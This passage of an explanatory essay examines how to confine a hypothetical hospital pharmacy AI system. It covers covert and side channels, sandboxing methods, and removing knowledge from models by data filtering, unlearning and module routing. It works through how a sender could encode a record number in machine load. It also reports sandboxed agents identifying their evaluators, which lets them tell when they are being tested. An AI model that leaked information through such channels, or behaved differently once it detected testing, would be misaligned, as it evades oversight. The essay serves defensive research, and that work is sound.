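Some of the leaks Lampson describes are obvious, such as saving the data in a file or sending a message. Others are harder to spot. The program could encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could lock and unlock a shared file, so that another program receives one bit each time it checks whether the file is free. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could measure the slowdown. Lampson sorts these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information. Covert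 channels are side channels in the sense used here.

Lampson's list of paths by which information can get out also applies to premise 4, which is about information getting in, because every leak has a receiver. If the pharmacy's core and language model share a computer, the core could detect a slowdown and infer that the next note is long.

The simplest rule that guarantees confinement is *total isolation*, under which the program keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program. Lampson considers this impractical because the program could not even use the operating system. He therefore lets the program call trusted programs, but requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too.

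The second half of that rule matters for the pharmacy. If the language model can search the web, the web is an indirect source for the core, although only 19 bits per order reach it. The hospital has to either list the sources that its sources use or confine the language model as well.

### What each kind of isolation still trusts

Engineers can isolate a program at several levels. In the table, *kernel* means the central part of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware.

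| Method | What it separates | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | One program from the kernel services it does not need | The kernel, and the people who wrote the limits |
| Container | A group of programs from the files, processes and network of the rest of the machine | The shared kernel, and the software that builds and runs containers |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system from others on the same hardware | The hardware, and the software that divides it up |
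| Physical disconnection | A computer from every network | The hardware, and whoever carries data in and out |

Process limits are the lightest kind of restriction. A program makes a *system call* to the kernel to open a file or send data, and a filter can refuse some of these calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes such a filter as a tool for building a sandbox, not a sandbox in itself. The filter can check which call the program made and the values passed directly with it, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory. It can therefore detect that a program is opening a file but not which file, because the file's name is in memory.

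Some system calls also run entirely outside the kernel, where the filter does not apply. On most Linux machines, reading the clock is one of these, so the hospital can't rely on a filter to stop the core from reading an unlogged clock.

Containers look like separate computers to the programs inside them but share one kernel. Microsoft does not consider a container a robust security boundary if the container's design lets a process with administrator rights interact with the host. Users also have to trust a lot of supporting software. NIST, the US standards agency, organises its container security advice around the hardware, the host's operating system, the software that runs containers, the images they start from, the registry that stores them, and the orchestrator that manages the containers. AISI's toolkit includes containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk tests.

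A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the software underneath. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has formally verified one such piece of software, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The proof establishes that no unauthorised party can read or modify a virtual machine's private data, and AWS stresses that it covers every possible scenario, including those that testing would miss. According to *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, the confidentiality result resembles noninterference. It holds only for a particular definition of what an observer can see, and it exempts some permitted flows of information.

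Physical disconnection comes closest to Lampson's total isolation. A disconnected pharmacy robot could not query a language model on another company's servers, so the hospital would have to run one itself. Somebody would also have to bring in prescriptions and software updates, and each delivery should be listed as an information source. The robot's camera and scale would still supply information.

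### Side channels

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, a computer that shares its processor fairly between two programs will slow one down when the other is busy. Verifying that the sharing is fair does not remove the channel this slowdown creates.

Channels of this kind are often noisy, but noise only slows them down. Lampson points out that a suitable code can get information through reliably however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero. Suppose one program sends bits by changing the machine's load, and another reads each bit correctly only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Each reading then carries at most

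1 − *H*(0.51) ≈ 0.00029 bits,

where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. A six-digit record number has about 19.9 bits, so sending one takes at least 69,000 readings. At 100 readings a second, that is less than twelve minutes.

This requires a sender that deliberately encodes the number. Nothing obvious would lead the pharmacy's language model to do that, and otherwise the core can pick up only what the delays happen to reveal, such as how messy a note is. The risk to the hospital is greater if one outside company supplies both programs, or if an attacker can influence both.

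Lampson's remedy is to fix in advance what enters each channel. Suppose the language model usually answers in one second and never takes more than five. If the interface delivers every answer after exactly five seconds, the delay carries no information, but the extra four seconds per order add up to about 67 minutes over a thousand orders. Lampson also suggests accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. If the interface delivers each answer at the end of the second in which it arrives, the core can observe only five different delays, which carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per answer. The added waiting falls to less than 17 minutes a day. An auditor can add those 2.3 bits per answer to the count of what the core could have learnt.

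The sandbox itself can also be an unlisted source of information. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments*, an agent that researchers told to investigate its surroundings identified AISI and the employee running it. Removing such details may not be enough. AISI notes that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest to an agent that someone is testing it.

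### Checking the list against the running system

In 2026, Anthropic (in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*) and OpenAI both reported that test environments meant to be closed had internet access. A list of sources describes what the designers intended, so someone has to check it against the running system. Anthropic now asks for that check before every evaluation of its models' hacking skills.

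The pharmacy could do the same each morning. A technician would try to reach things not on the list from inside the sandbox and confirm that each attempt fails. A monitor outside the sandbox could also compare the network traffic with the transcript, since a connection with no matching question would mean that either the list or the log is incomplete. These checks cover only the paths that somebody thought to try or monitor. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so premise 4 is probably the hardest of the five to establish.

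### Sandboxing and the oracle design

| | Sandbox | Readable core with oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in advance | The resources that a program may reach, such as files and network addresses | The questions, the permitted answers and the commands |
| Recorded | Whatever the operators choose to log | Every question and answer |
| Proved | Usually nothing, and sometimes the isolation itself | Rules about commands that hold whatever the answers are |
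| On a violation | The program stops, gets an error, or waits for a supervisor's decision | The interface rejects the answer or command, and the core does what its code specifies for that case |

A sandbox rule might let the core contact the language model's server, while the typed interface also specifies what can come back. Similarly, a log of connections shows that the core contacted the model at 9:14, whereas the transcript shows that the answer was product 417 and a count of 24. Linux filters don't log calls that they simply allow, but developers can choose a separate setting that logs a call and then permits it. The Linux kernel documentation recommends this setting for finding out which calls a program needs.

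In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala prefers proof to sandboxes. He argues that a sandbox cannot establish that a program does its job correctly, and typically cannot stop leaks through side channels. When a sandbox detects misbehaviour, it often can only halt the program, whereas a proof would have ruled out the misbehaviour in advance. Verified software can also run with less overhead because nothing has to monitor it.

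He is right about correctness. A pharmacy core that released the wrong tablets all day would never break a sandbox rule, because the sandbox allows it to release packets. The point about halting does not always apply. A Linux filter can kill the program, but it can also return an error or pass the request to a supervising program, which decides what to do. The program then has to handle any refusal, which many programs are not written to do. Halting a program that controls a machine can also leave it unclear what the machine has done. If the sandbox kills the core just after it commands the gripper to release a packet, nobody knows whether the patient's tray contains the drug.

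Moon and Varshney recommend running their verified framework inside a sandbox. They consider the two methods complementary because the proof covers the agent's typed actions, while the sandbox limits the damage from flaws in the underlying software.

They also rate the guarantee from sandboxing as merely "empirical", meaning that it rests on a finite number of tests, and they cite a serious flaw that remained in the Linux kernel for nearly ten years. The rating is fair for most sandboxes in use, but it understates what sandboxing can achieve, given the proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine.

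The case for combining them is even stronger in the pharmacy, because a sandbox also works on programs that nobody can prove much about, such as the camera network. The sandbox can keep the network off the internet and wipe its memory after each packet, which makes premises 4 and 5 easier to defend.

### The measured effect of web access

Web access usually improves a model's answers, though test scores can exaggerate the benefit. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without web search. They also counted the questions for which the agent found a page containing both the question and its answer.

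| Questions | Correct without search | Correct with search | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 |

On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before it found a page containing the answer and 90% of the time just after. The 8% figure counts having no answer yet as wrong.

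The share of the improvement that came from these pages varies widely. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 percentage points, but the agent found the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else. On MedMCQA, it found the answers to about a quarter of the questions. If those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, they contributed about 5 points of the 15-point gain.

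Wang and colleagues conclude that this contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where its searches found no web address associated with test questions, a gap that matches their figure. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and three leaked answers can explain at most 2 points of that gap.

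The results have two other limitations. The developers trained this agent to search, so it may do worse without the web than a similar model trained to answer from memory. A language model judged which pages contained answers. For Medbullets, it found 83% of the pages that humans had labeled as containing answers, so the true number of leaked answers is probably somewhat higher.

Limiting an agent to fewer sources does not necessarily prevent leakage. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents in the same sandbox with the same sources, and publishing the agents' searches, because commercial agents generally return only a summary and a list of pages.

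Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the same 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored only slightly higher with search (99%) than without it (97%). It could already answer nearly all the questions from knowledge in the model, which a sandbox could not have removed.

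## Removing knowledge from the model itself

Premise 5 requires people to know what knowledge the core and its components started with. This includes what a model learnt in training, which a list of sources does not cover. Developers can also try to reduce that knowledge through *capability restriction*, which means removing or withholding knowledge or skill from the model itself.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

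Suppose a prescription note names a drug but doesn't give the number of tablets. The pharmacy's language model might answer 28, because four-week courses are common in its training text. The transcript records 28 as an answer about the note, although the number came from neither the note nor a sensor. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) distinguishes knowledge stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, from information supplied in its context. The answer alone doesn't show which of the two it came from.

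The counting limit restricts the size of such an answer but not its subject. An auditor can argue that the core never learnt a fact because no source could observe it, but if the system uses a pretrained network, the auditor also has to show that the fact was missing from the network's training.

It is hard to show that a model lacks particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that large-scale pretraining, the main stage of training, gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". They give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. Testing whether particular documents were in the training data doesn't help much either. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that such tests barely beat chance for one group of models.

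Developers do not publish a full list of what they filter out of training data. Fortune (2025) quotes the researcher Stella Biderman, who calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, although OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for personal data and sexual content but describes filters tailored to individual harms as future work. A hospital that buys a model may therefore find out some of what the developer tried to exclude, but not what the model knows.

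### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to restrict a model's capabilities is to delete text about a subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless biology.

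Their full pipeline works as follows.

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the main training data.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the word search flags, which was 8.4% of the main data. The "weak" filter also deletes every flagged document from the main data, but it uses the classifier in the last stage of training, which covers 50 billion tokens.

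The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. They also scored below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but *circuit breaking* lowered scores further. Developers add this safeguard after training to scramble a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

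Filtering was much harder to undo. Anyone who can download a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps of such training. Filtering remained substantially effective through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't change the filtered models' scores.

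O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get and point out that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but nothing worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

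At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The unfiltered model had so little knowledge that this result is weak evidence about more knowledgeable models. Chen and colleagues left retraining attacks to future work.

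Chen and colleagues compared classifiers for filtering hazardous text out of training data. The one that best recognised such text in a set of artificial test documents was a large model with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones. Developers therefore can't use a filter's accuracy to infer what a model has failed to learn, and have to test the model.

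Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data, so that a harmless document could lose one hazardous sentence and keep the rest. They tried to remove medicine while preserving biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

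A model without medical knowledge will still answer medical questions. One such model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". If the pharmacy's language model had such a gap, a "don't know" option would help only if the model used it, as with the camera network's "none of these" code. Training can encourage this. Rathi and Radford trained a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training.

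According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

### Unlearning after training

A hospital can't retrain a commercial model from scratch. *Unlearning* methods try to erase a subject from a finished model instead. RMU, one of the best known, trains the model until its internal representation of text on the unwanted subject resembles a random vector, while keeping its representation of other text about the same.

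The effect of RMU is easy to reverse. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) retrained several small models that were supposed to know no biology. The RMU model caught up with an unfiltered model after 50 steps, while two filtered models took 325 and 350 steps. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing their strictest token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Retraining reversed most of its effect too.

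Such a quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge remained in the parameters. No one in the pharmacy will retrain the language model, but retraining may not be necessary. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recovered unlearned information just by rephrasing a question. An auditor who records that unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of a subject is probably wrong.

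### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also train a model to store its knowledge of a hazardous subject in one part of the network, then remove that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this with virology in a model of 0.7 billion parameters, using only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to decide which training updates went to the removable part.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and applied it to biology in a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology.

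1. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved part changes.
2. When it reads an article that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. When the label is uncertain, the whole network runs and changes as usual.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

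Reserving part of the model for hazardous knowledge is useful mainly because labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of those it flags are hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would remove fewer harmless ones but miss more hazardous ones, and the model learns as much from a missed document as from any other. But once the reserved part has started to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject.

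Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%,

whereas for a filter it is 100% by definition. The models in this test had at most 64 million parameters, which is tiny.

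Roland and colleagues extended the idea by giving a model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could train the model once, then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each of five combinations of subjects would cost five times as much.

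With half of the labels missing, a model whose module was off predicted text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Even the 60% figure is high partly because much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. As Roland and colleagues increased the model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened, and the gap for their own method widened about as much. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

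Switching the module back on restores the knowledge in full. The hospital would therefore have to trust the developer to leave it off, or get a copy of the model with the module deleted.

### Inferring what the developers removed

Deleting every statement of a fact from the training data leaves behind other statements that imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can sometimes infer the fact from these. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training example had named it. The paper reports successes on five tasks, without the models writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve.

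Later experiments found that models generalize surprisingly broadly from narrow hints. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable.

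None of these experiments tested whether a model can rebuild a subject that a filter has removed. They also concentrated the hints in a short period of extra training, while the hints that a filter misses are scattered among billions of words. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on one version of the test, so they evidently hadn't rebuilt much. But they were small, and a more capable model might rebuild more.

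The risk that a model will work out removed information also depends on what was removed. A laboratory procedure has many exact details, and a model is unlikely to guess them all. It is much easier to work out what a drug treats. If a developer deleted every sentence stating that product 610 treats HIV from the training data, a model could still infer this from leaflets that list product 610 beside other HIV drugs.

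### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers train models only on text written before a certain date. These models are a good test of whether a limit on knowledge holds, because they should not know about anything that happened later, and there are many later events to ask about. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls such models "vintage" and introduces talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text dated between 1700 and 1913.

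In the first of two tests for leaks, Luo and colleagues gave each model descriptions of historical events with their years and measured the probability it assigned to the text. The vintage models assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

They then asked the models to explain 1,744 events and say when each happened. Another model marked the answers, once requiring the correct year and once not.

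| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, with year | Later events recalled, with year | Later events recalled, year not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These low leak rates are hard to interpret. TypewriterLM recalls only 6% of the events it is supposed to recall, so it would probably miss most leaked events too. Talkie recalled no later event with its year, yet Luo and colleagues note that it can identify the US president in 1936. Only about nine of the 1,025 questions about later events exposed a leak, and only when the marking did not require the year.

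TypewriterLM had learnt about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the library's records. The recorded date for a journal can be the year the series began, so the filter let through later volumes of journals founded before 1913.

Facts can also leak in when developers teach a model to follow instructions, because they often use examples written by modern models. Luo and colleagues restricted the example answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, though people checked them. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser method, in which a modern model discards any example containing facts that could go out of date.

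Telling an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work well, though it would be much cheaper. *Reading or Remembering?* cites a study in which models recalled economic figures even after researchers told them to respect a historical cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge belongs to which period. Searches restricted by date can also return later information, because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to respect the date and measures how many of its claims cite later information. This training may be enough for testing forecasts, but the model still has the later knowledge.

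Luo and colleagues' filter let through some text from after its cutoff date, even though a date is about the simplest limit to put on a model's knowledge. "Hazardous biology" has a much vaguer boundary, so developers should expect more to get past a filter for it.

### The cost to general performance

| Study | Knowledge removed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | No observed loss on general tests |
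| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | No significant loss on prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | A slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | General training slows by 5% to 6% |
| Roland and colleagues | Any of four subjects | Nearly as good as an ordinary model on general text |
| Luo and colleagues | Everything after 1913 | 36.1% on a test of common sense, compared with 65.9% for a smaller modern model |

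Removing one subject does little harm to a model's other knowledge, at least in small models, and the harm is mostly to neighbouring subjects. The vintage models' performance suffers far more, largely because so little old text survives in digital form. Part of the gap between vintage and modern models comes from the test's modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

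### Limits on access and limits on knowledge

Closing a source and removing knowledge from a model each leave the other route open.

| | The model can consult a source on the subject | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Training covered the subject | It can recall the facts or look them up | It can recall them |
| Developers removed the subject | It can look them up | It would have to infer them |

Gemini's medical score without the web belongs in the top right of the table, and the filtered models that read scientific abstracts belong in the bottom left. A developer who wants a model to be unable to help with biological weapons therefore needs to limit both what the model knows and what it can read. This is difficult with open-weight models, because whoever downloads one decides what it can read.

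The two limits also differ in how well an outsider can check them. The transcript shows everything the core received from its sources, provided the list of sources is complete. There is no comparable record of the knowledge a model contains. Testers can only ask it questions, and as talkie shows, the leaks they find can depend on how they score the answers.

The pharmacy can't remove medical knowledge from its language model, because the model needs it to read prescriptions. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate wanted and unwanted knowledge that overlap this much. The hospital could satisfy premise 5 more crudely by assuming that the model knows everything ever published. The auditor could then no longer claim that the system didn't know what a drug treats. But record numbers and patient lists are not public, and if the hospital never lets anyone train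 a model on them, the system can learn them only through the sources on the list.
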